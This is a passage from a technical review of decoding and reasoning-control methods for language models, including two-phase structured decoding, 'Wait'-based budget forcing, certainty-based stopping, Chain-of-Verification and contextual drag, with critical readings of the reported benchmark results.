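*The Format Tax* (2026), by Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, reports accuracy losses in every open-weight model they tested, while recent closed models mostly avoided them. The loss came from asking for the format in the prompt, and masking tokens added little. Letting the model reason first and format afterwards recovered most of the lost accuracy. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) cites a causal analysis that found no effect of output format in 43 of 48 scenarios. The general claim of 2024 therefore looks too strong. The narrower point about field order does not depend on that claim, since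 a model that has to answer first has no written reasoning to use.

### Free text first, then the constraint

Putting the reasoning field first solves the ordering problem, but the model still has to write its reasoning inside the format. Two-phase structured decoding leaves the reasoning outside it:

1. The model writes freely, and the decoder masks nothing.
2. After each token, the decoder checks for a trigger. This can be a delimiter, the end-of-thinking token or the token with which the model tries to end its response.
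3. Once the trigger appears, the decoder applies the grammar and masks every token that would break it. The model can still read its reasoning as part of the input.
4. When the structured part is complete, the response ends or the model returns to free text.

CRANE, the method of Banerjee and colleagues, returns to free text after each constrained expression. The prompt and its worked examples encourage the model to put mathematical expressions between double angle brackets. The grammar applies whenever the model is writing inside these brackets, so CRANE also constrains expressions in the middle of the reasoning.

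Banerjee and colleagues tested nine open models on GSM-Symbolic, which replaces the numbers in mathematics problems with variables and asks for a formula. The table gives averages over the nine models, calculated from the paper's results.

| Method | Correct (%) | Valid expressions (%) | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text, no reasoning | 27.0 | 86.0 | 38 |
| Constrained from the start | 28.3 | 96.2 | 26 |
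| Free text with reasoning | 31.6 | 88.9 | 185 |
| CRANE | 36.7 | 93.7 | 196 |

The constraint did not harm models that were already answering without reasoning. It did worse than free reasoning because it left no room to reason. CRANE's further gain of about 5 points over free reasoning is harder to attribute to better reasoning, because the share of valid expressions rose by almost as much. Corrected syntax may account for much of the gain, but not all of it, because Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Coder-14B each gained 3 points with no change in validity.

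In a second test, three models translated 203 logic problems from the FOLIO dataset into formal notation. The grammar allowed reasoning in comments, so even fully constrained models could reason before answering. They did at least as well as unconstrained models (37.4% against 37.0% for Qwen2.5-7B, and 39.4% against 32.0% for Llama-3.1-8B). CRANE scored 3 to 7 points higher still, a difference of 6 to 14 problems.

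### Choosing the trigger

A badly chosen trigger can cause premature closure. Nguyen and colleagues let the model reason in free text, then forced a JSON object containing only the final answer. In one version, either an opening brace or the end of the response triggered the constraint, while in the other only the end of the response did. They compared both versions with a baseline that enforced JSON from the first token, using a schema with a reasoning field before the answer. The table gives percentage accuracy on GSM8K without worked examples.

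| Model | JSON throughout | Brace or end of response | End of response only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 89.2 | 79.1 | 91.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 85.7 | 61.9 | 93.4 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 46.7 | 69.0 | 83.0 |

Qwen3.5-9B lost more than 31 points when a brace triggered the switch to structured output. Braces also occur in mathematical notation, so some of them probably triggered the switch too early and cut the reasoning off. Waiting for the model to end its response avoids this.

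The scores in the last column are also higher than those from using JSON throughout, but part of that gap comes from outputs with broken syntax. For Qwen3.5-9B, 8% of the fully constrained responses were invalid, which could account for nearly all of its loss. On other tasks, using JSON throughout sometimes gave higher scores. For example, Qwen3-8B scored 78.4% with it on the letter task and 74.0% with two-phase decoding.

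Nguyen and colleagues also report large gains over CRANE on GSM-Symbolic, for example 59% against 33% for Llama-3.1-8B. This comparison is weak because they graded their own outputs by hand and ignored differences between kinds of division and rounding, whereas the CRANE figures came from a program that checked whether formulas were equivalent.

The constrained phase can also fail to copy the conclusion of the reasoning. In one GSM8K response, the free text ended on $52,500 but the JSON field contained 52. In another, the text ended on 0 but the field contained 30. All four answers were wrong, but the examples show that the model generates the final field rather than copying it, so a valid format doesn't guarantee that the field agrees with the reasoning.

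### When the reasoning never ends

Reasoning models already have a natural trigger, the end-of-thinking token. *Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling* (Štulc and Drchal, 2026) uses it for a task in which the model marks passages of a text, such as names or grammatical errors, by copying the text exactly and inserting labelled tags around them. The decoder permits only tokens that continue the copy or form a valid tag.

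The decoder applies the mask only after the model closes its reasoning, because a mask applied from the first token would also force the reasoning to copy the text. Some models can skip the reasoning and answer at once. A decoder still waiting for the closing marker would then leave the whole answer unconstrained. For these models, the first step permits either the marker that opens the reasoning or a valid start of the answer.

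Across the model settings that Štulc and Drchal tested with every method, models altered the text in 34.6% of responses without the constraint and 0.01% with it. Both conditions ran at about 19 tokens per second. More reasoning raised the main accuracy score, averaged over six datasets, by 2.6 to 6.7 points for each of four models, but results on single datasets varied widely. With low reasoning effort instead of none, Qwen3.8-27B gained 25 points at finding grammatical errors and lost 5 on a multilingual set of names. Štulc and Drchal did not test a reasoning model with the constraint active during its reasoning, so these figures do not isolate the benefit of leaving the reasoning unconstrained.

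A third approach, listing the passages with a few words of context, was more accurate than constrained tagging on four of the six datasets. A model that copies the whole text must decide at every possible passage whether to open a tag, and it opened too many. On CoNLL-2003, a set of news sentences, 12.8% of its tags had the right label but the wrong boundaries, compared with 3.7% for the list.

The constraint takes effect only if the model finishes reasoning. A model that uses up its budget (18,000 tokens in this study), or ends its turn while still reasoning, leaves an empty answer. Of 255,312 constrained responses, 56 (0.022%) failed to reproduce the text, but this rate is a poor guide to long tasks because nearly all the responses dealt with a single short input. Only ten of the short-input responses failed, all because the reasoning never closed. In the other 2,382 responses, the model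 had to tag 64 sentences at once, and 46 (about 1.9%) failed. In 28 of those 46, the budget ran out during the answer. In the worst combination of model and setting, the reasoning never closed on 5.5% of the long inputs.

An empty answer can also look correct, because the right response to a text with nothing to mark has no tags. Two of the ten failures on short inputs would have received full marks under one common score. A developer could force the end-of-thinking token before the budget runs out, but the model would then answer from unfinished reasoning.

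### A wrong answer that survives free reasoning

Two-phase decoding can't help when the model reasons freely and still keeps its first guess. *Committed Before Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) studied such a case with a single question. A user wants to wash a car at a car wash 100 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. The user has to drive because the car must be there.

Jo put the question to Qwen3-8B under five system prompts, with thinking on and off. Each of the ten combinations had 20 sampled responses and one greedy response, 210 in all. The model recommended walking in 194, driving (the correct answer) in 10 and neither in 6. In every combination, 85 to 100% of the sampled responses committed to the wrong answer. Thinking helped very little, although nine of the ten correct answers came with thinking on.

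In the first run, which had a limit of 1,024 tokens, thinking seemed to help because the wrong rate with it on was only 45 to 95%. But 31 responses ran out of tokens while the model was still thinking, so they contained no answer to count as wrong. When Jo raised the limit to 4,096 tokens, no responses were cut off and the apparent benefit disappeared.

Jo also looked for the answer in the model's activations, using a second model trained to answer questions about them. Just before the first recommendation, the second model's reading was "walk" for 15 of 22 selected responses, compared with 17% of its readings on unrelated text. The reading was "walk" even for five of the six responses that went on to recommend driving. This is consistent with the model favouring walking early and longer reasoning occasionally changing the answer. But the readings depended heavily on how Jo worded the question,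 and they did not become significantly stronger as the reasoning went on. Jo did not run the truncation test, so it remains uncertain when the model settled on an answer.

Jo also claims that requiring a set answer structure makes the error worse. Two of the system prompts required the STAR format (situation, task, action, result), and Jo suggests that its early "Action" slot locks in the commitment. The table gives the number of wrong commitments among the 20 sampled responses in each combination.

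| System prompt | STAR required | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 17 | 17 |
| Role | No | 18 | 18 |
| Role and STAR | Yes | 20 | 20 |
| Role and user profile | No | 20 | 17 |
| Role, user profile and STAR | Yes | 20 | 17 |

The evidence for this claim is thin. Adding STAR to the role prompt produced two more errors in each thinking mode. Adding it to the prompt with the user profile, which said that the car was in the driveway, did not change the number of errors. With thinking off, that prompt's error rate was already 100% without STAR. The model was wrong in 77 of 80 sampled responses with STAR and 107 of 120 without it. This difference could easily be due to chance (Fisher's exact test, two-sided *p* ≈ 0.11). The error was also so common without STAR that it had little room to increase.

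The proposed mechanism doesn't fit the thinking mode well either, because the model has finished its free reasoning before it reaches the template. In one response that Jo describes in detail, the reasoning covered walking speed, weather and effort. It briefly mentioned that the car might already be parked near the car wash, but never established where the car was. The model then wrote "Walk to the car wash" in the "Action" slot.

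## Replacing the end of thinking with "Wait": budget forcing

A reasoning model chooses when to stop thinking, and it can stop too soon. The choice appears in the output as a single token, the end-of-thinking token, so the software around the model can override it. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, proposed a simple way of doing this that they call budget forcing:

1. The model writes its chain of thought while the decoder counts the tokens.
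2. If the model is about to write the end-of-thinking token before a minimum budget, the decoder blocks that token and appends "Wait" instead.
3. The model continues from the extended text, which still contains its first conclusion. The decoder can repeat step 2 several times.
4. If the chain reaches a maximum budget, the decoder inserts the end-of-thinking token itself, optionally followed by "Final Answer:".
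5. The model writes its answer.

In one example, the model counts the letter r in "raspberry" and gets 2. The decoder stops the model from ending its reasoning and adds "Wait". The model then rereads the question, counts again and answers 3.

The maximum budget can cause the premature closure that the minimum budget is meant to prevent, because step 4 forces an answer, just as the truncation test does when it cuts the reasoning short.

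### The original gains

Muennighoff and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces from a Gemini model, which took 26 minutes on 16 graphics processors. They tested the resulting model, s1-32B, on the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), the 500 competition problems of MATH500 and the 198 science questions of GPQA-Diamond. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

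| Setting | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| No budget forcing | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| Maximum of about 30,000 tokens only | 50.0 | 93.0 | 57.6 |
| Two continuations, no added word | 50.0 | 90.2 | 55.1 |
| Two continuations with "Hmm" | 50.0 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| Two continuations with "Wait" | 53.3 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| Main reported result | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |

The best-known result is s1-32B's rise on AIME from 50.0% to 56.7%, well above the 44.6% scored by OpenAI's o1-preview. The rise is two more problems out of 30. "Wait" beat "Hmm" by one problem. When Muennighoff and colleagues compared two training sets whose scores differed by one AIME problem, the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −13 to +20 points, so the exam has too few problems to rank settings with scores this close. The small gain on MATH500 came entirely from the maximum on thinking length,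 which lets a model stuck in a loop give its best guess.

They also found that accuracy on AIME levelled off after six continuations, and that blocking the end-of-thinking token too often could send the model into repetitive loops.

### Repaired and lost answers

The decoder adds "Wait" whether the model's current answer is right or wrong. The model may then correct a wrong answer or abandon a correct one, so forcing helps only if it corrects more answers than it spoils.

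Suppose a model first answers 70 of 100 questions correctly. After "Wait" is added, it corrects 6 of its 30 errors but gets 5 of its 70 correct answers wrong. Eleven answers have switched between right and wrong, for a net gain of one and a total of 71. With a perfect signal that applied "Wait" only to the errors, the total would have been 76.

If *a* is the initial accuracy, *r* the share of errors repaired and *l* the share of correct answers lost, then

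change in accuracy = (1 − *a*) × *r* − *a* × *l*

In the example, *r* is 20% and *l* is about 7.1%. The table applies the same two rates to models of different initial accuracy.

| Right at first | Repaired | Lost | Right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10.0 | 3.6 | 56.4 |
| 70 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 71.0 |
| 90 | 2.0 | 6.4 | 85.6 |

When a model is more accurate, forcing has fewer errors to repair and more correct answers to lose. If the repair rate *r* and the loss rate *l* stayed constant, repeated forcing would move accuracy toward *r*/(*r* + *l*), here about 74%, whether it started higher or lower. In practice, both rates vary with the model and the questions, so they have to be measured experimentally.

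### Most answers do not change

Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, examined individual answers on AIME 2024. In the published outputs of s1-32B, the results for two problems changed early on. The model solved only the first with one "Wait" and only the second with two. Accuracy rose at the fourth "Wait" and fell at the fifth because the model kept changing its answer to one problem.

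Wu then ran four other models several times each. The table gives their accuracy and the share of answers that stayed the same after each "Wait", both as percentages.

| Model | Accuracy with 0, 1 and 2 "Wait"s | Unchanged after first | Unchanged after second |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.3, 30.0, 30.0 | 85.0 | 98.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 13.3, 14.4, 15.6 | 85.6 | 87.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 15.6, 16.7, 18.9 | 70.0 | 82.0 |
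| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 77.8, 77.8, 77.8 | 98.9 | 97.8 |

The last model is a reasoning model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. About 22% of its answers were wrong, but only about 1% of its answers changed after the first "Wait". More than half of its second continuations repeated the previous response word for word. One would expect this from a model that has already committed to an answer. However, Wu let each model finish its response, including the answer, and then sent the response back with "Wait" added. A model may be less likely to change an answer after writing it out than after an interruption in its reasoning.

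Wu also argues that the maximum budget, rather than "Wait", produced most of the apparent link between longer reasoning and higher accuracy in the s1 experiments. Lowering the maximum forces premature answers on more problems, so accuracy falls. The Qwen2.5 models began to lose correct answers when the limit was about 100 tokens below their original output length. s1-32B could sometimes still answer correctly with a third of its original output, because its reasoning contained more repetition.

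### A learned replacement for "Wait"

Researchers chose "Wait" by trying a few words. In *Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling*, Ringel, Tolochinsky and Romano (2025) trained a replacement. They added a new token to the vocabulary of three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and used GRPO to adjust only the vector that represents this token. The reward had one part for a correct answer and one for putting the answer in the requested box.

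The table shows percentage accuracy without forcing, with "Wait" and with the learned token, with up to three continuations allowed. GSM8K here is a corrected version of the grade-school problems.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | 78.1, 80.1, 83.7 | 79.9, 81.2, 82.5 | 23.9, 23.9, 24.1 |
| Qwen-7B | 88.8, 91.7, 94.9 | 89.4, 92.2, 92.9 | 46.1, 47.2, 46.8 |
| Llama-8B | 78.4, 84.9, 93.8 | 79.6, 86.0, 90.0 | 35.7, 38.4, 41.3 |

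These results for forcing are better than Wu's and rest on many more responses. On the two easier sets, both "Wait" and the learned token helped all three models. On AIME, the gains were small except for Llama-8B. Replacing "Wait" with the instruction "Critique your previous step and try again" made almost no difference on GSM8K for the two larger models and lowered the smallest model's accuracy by two points.

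In one problem that the model corrected, a farm collects 252 eggs a day and sells them at $2 a dozen. The model first calculated weekly earnings of $7,938. After the learned token, it generated "no, let me try that again" and reached the correct answer of $294.

Ringel and colleagues also counted how often the smallest model switched between right and wrong answers. For every 100 questions on GSM8K, the learned token corrected about 7 wrong answers and made 2 or 3 right answers wrong. On MATH500, it corrected 4 per 100 and made 1 or 2 wrong. On AIME 2024, in three of four settings, it corrected 8 or 9 per 100 and made the same number wrong. Two independent samples from the same unchanged model would also differ equally often in both directions, so the AIME switches may be due to chance, but the GSM8K switches are too lopsided to explain that way.

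Some of the apparent gain comes from answer formatting. When marked by a strict program that accepts only boxed answers, the smallest model scored 66% on GSM8K without forcing, 63% with "Wait" and 81% with the learned token. When another language model checked the answers that the program could not parse, the scores were 78%, 80% and 84%. The strict marking therefore made "Wait" look harmful and exaggerated the benefit of the learned token, whose training rewarded boxed answers.

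### When more thinking lowers accuracy

Adding "Wait" a few times may help even where adding it many times lowers accuracy. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) tested the same three distilled models on GSM8K, MATH-500 and AIME 2024, repeatedly adding "Wait" during decoding. For every model on every test, accuracy first rose with the length of the reasoning and then fell. In one case it rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as the average chain grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then dropped to 70.3% at about 16,000 tokens. The curves include runs that capped the reasoning below the model's normal length, so some of the initial rise may come from lifting the cap rather than from adding "Wait".

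Ghosal and colleagues suggest that extra thinking mainly makes the answers more varied. They illustrate this with answers that lie on a line. The model's answers follow a bell curve with mean μ_m and variance σ_m², and the reward is a bell curve with mean μ_r and variance σ_r². The average reward is then

E = 1/√(2π(σ_r² + σ_m²)) × exp(−(μ_r − μ_m)² / (2(σ_r² + σ_m²)))

The first factor shrinks as the answers spread out, while the exponential grows because a wider spread reaches a reward peak far from the model's usual answer. The average reward is highest when σ_m² = (μ_r − μ_m)² − σ_r². If the right-hand side is negative, any extra spread lowers the reward.

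| Distance from usual answer to reward peak (σ_r = 1) | No spread | σ_m² = 8 | σ_m² = 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.004 | 0.081 | 0.038 |
| 0 | 0.399 | 0.133 | 0.040 |

Extra variety therefore helps on questions the model usually gets wrong and hurts on those it usually gets right, a trade-off similar to the one between repaired and lost answers. In support of this, Ghosal and colleagues sampled several answers after each "Wait" and found that the answers became more varied, steeply once accuracy was falling.

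They conclude that the gains from extra thinking are an illusion, which seems too strong. The model is only an analogy, since the answers to a maths problem do not lie on a line where near misses earn partial reward. The rise in variety also does not show that variety caused the errors, because loops and confused reasoning could produce both. The egg calculation also looks like an ordinary correction.

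They advise spending the tokens on several independent chains and taking the most common answer. With 16,000 tokens, this gave up to 22% higher accuracy than one extended chain. Muennighoff and colleagues had instead found that majority voting could not match budget forcing. But they applied voting to Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and budget forcing to s1-32B, its fine-tuned version, so their comparison also reflects the difference between the models.

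### Stopping when the model is certain

Forcing would do less damage if the decoder could leave correct answers alone. In *Certainty-Guided Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Nogueira, Sun and colleagues (2025) use the model's own probabilities to decide when to end the reasoning. Every 1,000 tokens, the decoder forces a trial answer, as in the truncation test. Its certainty is the lowest probability among its tokens, so a single low-probability digit in the answer 204 makes the certainty low. If the certainty reaches a threshold, the reasoning ends. Otherwise the decoder discards the trial answer and the model continues, up to 32,000 tokens.

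The tests covered three models on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, with 64 runs each. At a certainty threshold of 0.99, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B averaged 13.98 correct answers, compared with 14.31 at the full budget, and saved about 1,060 tokens per problem. At 0.96, it averaged 13.41 correct answers and saved about 1,760 tokens per problem. Certainty-based stopping is therefore mainly a way to save tokens, with a small loss of accuracy.

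The method can also abstain when the certainty stays below the threshold. When a correct answer earned one point and an error lost one, the 14-billion-parameter model scored −0.78 at the end, barely better than the −1.38 it scored by answering everything. These scores imply that it answered about 28.7 problems with at least 0.99 certainty and got about 14.8 of them wrong. Phi-4-reasoning-plus did much better, getting about 21.4 right and 4.1 wrong.

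For the 14-billion-parameter model, waiting longer made the signal worse. Its score peaked at 6.9 after 11,000 tokens, so among the answers that passed the threshold later, errors outnumbered correct answers by nearly eight per run. Average certainty kept rising toward 1 even after the number of correct answers had levelled off. Continued reasoning can evidently make a model more certain of a wrong answer as well as a right one, so premature closure can itself trigger a rule that stops reasoning at a certainty threshold.

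Nogueira and colleagues also combined the two methods, adding "Wait" only if the model ended its reasoning with low certainty. They report, without figures, that accuracy largely matched the normal level for the 14-billion-parameter model and could fall below it for a 70-billion-parameter one. Developers can also influence when a model stops during training, for instance with rewards that discourage needless continuation, or by rejecting an agent's first answer.

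### Models that learn the training budget

Training can teach a model to stop early. Reinforcement learning usually limits the length of each response to save computing time, and a response that reaches the limit without an answer earns no reward. *Budget Internalization* (Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues, 2026) shows that small models carry this limit over into later use.

Qwen3.5-4B was trained on mathematics with GRPO and a limit of about 4,000 tokens. On the AIME problems of 2024 and 2025, the trained model scored 34.8 points higher than the original when both could use 4,000 tokens, but 30.2 points lower when both could use 64,000. At the larger budget, the original averaged about 27,000 tokens and the trained model about 5,000. Versions of Gemma and Nemotron showed the same reversal on AIME.

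Adding "Wait" did not undo the effect. Zavidnyi and colleagues removed the trained model's final answer and end-of-thinking token, added "Wait" and let the model continue, repeating this up to four times. With a 64,000-token budget, accuracy did not change on AIME, but it rose by 2.7 points on GPQA-Diamond and 5.0 points on a set of programming tasks. With a 4,000-token budget, accuracy fell by 36 points on AIME and 51 points on GPQA-Diamond, probably because the continuation used up the tokens needed for an answer.

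They conclude that training compressed the model's reasoning rather than merely teaching it to stop early. The experiment doesn't fully separate these explanations. The forced model wrote only about 2,600 extra tokens, so it probably began to wrap up again soon after each "Wait". The experiment therefore doesn't show how it would perform with a chain as long as the original model's.

Enforcing a maximum thinking length was more useful than enforcing a minimum. With a limit of 4,000 tokens, the original model almost always ran out of tokens before answering. Forcing an answer at that point raised its accuracy by 56 points on GPQA-Diamond, 14.5 on the programming tasks and 9 on AIME. On many science questions, then, the model could already answer correctly long before it would have stopped.

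Zavidnyi and colleagues then varied the training, this time with a limit of about 8,000 tokens in the reinforcement learning runs. The table shows AIME accuracy in per cent.

| Training | 8,000 tokens allowed | 64,000 tokens allowed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.2 | 78.8 |
| Standard GRPO | 50.4 | 56.5 |
| GRPO, ignoring responses that hit the limit | 38.3 | 59.7 |
| GRPO, extra penalty close to the limit | 44.2 | 50.0 |
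| GRPO, forced answer at the limit | 7.0 | 77.2 |
| GRPO, stronger pull toward the original model | 32.4 | 70.1 |
| Imitating correct chains that ended naturally within 4,000 tokens | 7.8 | 83.0 |
| Imitating chains cut at 4,000 tokens, with a correct forced answer | 18.5 | 40.4 |

The last two rows are the most informative about premature closure. Both sets of examples were short and ended in correct answers. The model kept its ability to use a long budget when the examples had finished naturally, but lost about half of its accuracy when they had been cut off. Imitating forced answers seems to have taught it to answer in the middle of its reasoning, even when it needed to continue. Most of these variants had only one training run, and all the models were small, so the size of the effect in larger models is unknown.

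### An end marker that does not end the reasoning

Budget forcing relies on the end-of-thinking token to control whether a model keeps reasoning. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, found that inserting this token does not always stop the reasoning. They used two methods that insert it early, one when the model is confident enough in a trial answer and the other when successive trial answers agree. Sometimes the model continued reasoning in the answer and later wrote a second end-of-thinking token itself. They call this spurious termination.

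| Model | Second marker, confidence method (%) | Second marker, agreement method (%) |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| R1-Distill-14B | 16.3 | 28.4 |
| QwQ-32B | 33.9 | 22.8 |

These are averages over five tests of mathematics and science. None of the models wrote a second marker when it ended its reasoning on its own. In R1-Distill-14B on MATH-500, the rate of second markers was low when the early exit removed less than a fifth of the reasoning and about 40% when it removed more than nine tenths. The text before the second marker contained many words such as "Wait", while the text after it usually contained none.

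Spurious termination makes an early exit appear to save more tokens than it does. The confidence method cut QwQ-32B's thinking by 44%, from an average of 4,868 tokens to 2,707. But the answers grew from 636 tokens to 2,282, so the total fell by only 9%.

Koh and colleagues suspected that the model paid too little attention to the inserted marker. When they increased attention to it in R1-Distill-14B, the rate under the confidence method fell from 16.3% to 3.8%. Increasing attention to other nearby tokens did not have this effect. Adding a short phrase to announce the answer before the marker lowered the rate further, to 0.1%. Blocking the second marker made the answers longer and less accurate, since the model kept reasoning without a way to close it.

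Some of the hidden reasoning was useful. Among the MATH-500 responses with spurious termination, accuracy fell from 91.9% to 79.8% when increased attention to the end-of-thinking marker made the model answer sooner. In many of these responses, the model had ended its thinking before its reasoning supported an answer, then finished reasoning after the marker.

This affects any method that relies on a marked boundary between reasoning and answer. If a truncation test inserted only the marker, a model could finish its reasoning after the cut and so match its eventual answer. The curve would then falsely show premature confidence. The usual test also inserts the opening of an answer, which leaves less room for further reasoning. In R1-Distill-14B, inserting a template for the boxed answer directly after the marker reduced the rate to 1.6%.

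Two-phase structured decoding avoids the problem as long as the model writes the marker itself. If the decoder inserts the marker, the grammar blocks any reasoning that might have followed. The output will still look complete, so developers should record which answers followed a forced marker and check their accuracy separately.

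## Draft, check, revise: Chain-of-Verification and later pipelines

Adding "Wait" makes a model reconsider its answer while its first conclusion is still in the context. Other methods use separate model calls to draft, check and revise the answer. Such a pipeline can undo premature closure only if the check does not simply repeat the draft's conclusion, which later research has found harder to achieve than the first results suggested.

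### Speculative decoding drafts and verifies to save time

The name "draft-then-verify" also covers speculative decoding, which has a different purpose. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias described it in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (2023). A small draft model proposes several tokens, and a large target model computes its own probabilities for all of them in a single pass, which takes less time than having the large model generate them one by one.

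Let *p* and *q* be the probabilities that the target model and the draft model assign to a token. The decoder accepts a drafted token with probability min(1, *p*/*q*). If it rejects the token, it discards everything drafted after it and draws a replacement from the tokens for which *p* > *q*, with probability proportional to *p* − *q*.

Suppose only two tokens are possible, A and B. The target model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the draft model gives them 0.9 and 0.1.

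| Token | Drafted | Chance of acceptance | Drafted and accepted | Added as a replacement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 2/3 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The draft model proposes A too often, so the decoder replaces a third of its As with B, which makes the final probabilities equal the target model's. This works for any vocabulary. If the target model gives a token probability *p* and the draft model gives it *q*, the token is drafted and accepted with probability min(*p*, *q*). Where *p* is larger, replacements add the missing *p* − *q*, which brings the total to *p*.

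The user therefore gets A 60% of the time, whether or not it is correct, just as if the target model had worked alone. If A is correct, the check has lowered its probability from the draft model's 0.9 to 0.6. This "verification" compares the draft with the target model rather than with the facts, so it can't correct the target model's errors.

Some newer versions check whole reasoning steps instead of tokens and give up this exactness. *ConfSpec* (Liu and He, 2026) compared several of them, using a 1.5-billion-parameter draft model and a 32-billion-parameter target model. The target alone averaged 82.0% on five tests. SpecReason, which has the target score each drafted step, averaged 64.8% at a lenient setting and ran 1.72 times as fast. At a strict setting, it averaged 76.5% but was slightly slower than the target alone. Liu and He's own method matched the target's accuracy at up to 2.24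 times the speed. All of these methods aim to preserve the target's accuracy.

### Chain-of-Verification

In September 2023, Dhuliawala and colleagues, from Meta and ETH Zurich, described a pipeline meant to correct errors in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*. A single model carries out all four steps:

1. It answers the user's question. This is the draft.
2. It reads the question and the draft, and writes questions that would check the draft's facts.
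3. It answers the checking questions. In the better versions it can't see the draft at this point.
4. It reads the draft together with the checking questions and their answers, and writes a revised response.

For example, a user asks for politicians born in New York City, and the model's draft lists Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and Michael Bloomberg. The model then generates a checking question about each one's birthplace. It answers Chicago, New York and Boston, and removes Clinton and Bloomberg in the revision.

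The method relies on the model's ability to recall facts that it failed to use in the draft. On list questions of this kind, only about 17% of the names Llama 65B gave were correct, but it answered about 70% of the separate checking questions correctly. Hiding the draft matters because its errors can influence the answers. If the context lists Clinton among politicians born in New York, "New York" becomes a more probable answer to the question about her birthplace. The wording of the questions can also influence the answers. Yes-or-no questions worked less well than open ones because the model tended to answer yes whether or not the statement was true.

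Dhuliawala and colleagues compared several ways of answering the checking questions. The table gives the percentage of correct names on 56 list questions and the percentage of facts in short biographies that Wikipedia supported.

| How the model answers the checking questions | List questions | Biographies |
|---|---|---|
| No checking | 17 | 55.9 |
| In the same prompt that contains the draft | 29 | 60.8 |
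| All together, without the draft | 36 | not reported |
| Each in its own prompt, without the draft | 32 | 63.7 |
| Each in its own prompt, then an explicit comparison with the draft | not reported | 71.4 |

Hiding the draft improved both tasks. Splitting the verification questions into separate prompts brought no further gain on the lists, though a four-point difference on 56 test questions means little. The largest gain on biographies came from making the model state whether each answer agreed with the draft.

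Much of the improvement came from deleting claims. In the version that did best on lists, the average number of wrong names fell from 2.95 to 0.68, but the number of correct names also fell, from 0.59 to 0.38. Biographies shrank from 16.6 facts to 12.3. At the reported accuracies, that removes nearly four false facts per biography and about half a true one. This is an improvement if false statements do more harm than omissions. Chain-of-Verification was therefore better at removing unsupported claims than at finding correct ones. If the model has learned something false, it will probably give the same false answer to the checking question.

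### The objection from reasoning tasks

One month later, Huang, Chen and colleagues published *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They asked models to answer a question, look for problems in that answer and answer again, with no outside information. GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's fell from 75.9% to 74.7% after two rounds.

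Earlier studies had reported gains from self-correction, but Huang and colleagues found that some of them had used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. With that help, GPT-3.5 reached 84.3%. This method never loses a correct answer in revision because it revises only wrong ones, and anyone who already had the correct answers would not need the model.

The two results are compatible. Chain-of-Verification turns a list or a biography into small factual questions that the model can answer without seeing the draft. Huang and colleagues asked the model to find a fault in an argument it could still see, and the review prompt gave it no new information. A mathematics problem often doesn't split into independent questions, because each step depends on the one before. The models of 2023 had also received little or no training in checking their own reasoning. Developers have since trained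 models to revise and check drafts, so the 2023 accuracies are weak evidence about current systems.

### Contextual drag

The reasoning models of 2025 can check, backtrack and start again within one response. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether this protects them from a wrong draft. They evaluated 11 models on eight tasks in mathematics, science, code and puzzles. For each task, they kept only questions on which the three strongest open models had produced at least two right and two wrong responses, and used wrong responses as drafts. Each tested model then attempted the questions with no draft, one wrong draft or two. They prompted it to check each draft step by step, give a verdict and then write a correct solution.

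A wrong draft typically lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 percentage points. On the 21 selected problems from a 2025 competition, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 91.1% to 84.8% with one wrong draft, while Gemini 3 Pro's stayed at 99.4%. Open models lost more. On 653 selected problems from the Game of 24, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 78.5% to 43.4% with one wrong draft and to 25.5% with two.

Cheng and colleagues also used the Game of 24 to measure how much of a draft survives in the new answer. Players combine four numbers into an expression that equals 24, for example (10 × 10 − 4) / 4. Each expression can be drawn as a tree, with the numbers at the ends and the operations where branches meet. The distance between two expressions is the number of edits needed to turn one tree into the other. Solutions written after a wrong draft were closer to that draft than solutions written without one, so the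 model was reusing parts of the draft's structure even when writing a new solution.

Even when the model was told that the draft was wrong and warned not to copy its answer, accuracy still dropped substantially on every benchmark in this test except MMLU-Redux, which depends more on knowledge. Cheng and colleagues also looked at only the responses in which the model had correctly judged the draft to be wrong. In these cases, the two Nemotron models partly recovered and sometimes did better than with no draft, but GPT-OSS-20B did not. On AIME 2024, it solved 28.5% of problems after rejecting the draft, compared with 51.9% without a draft. These percentages cover different sets of responses, so the gap is only approximate, but selecting for correct verdicts should have favoured the model.

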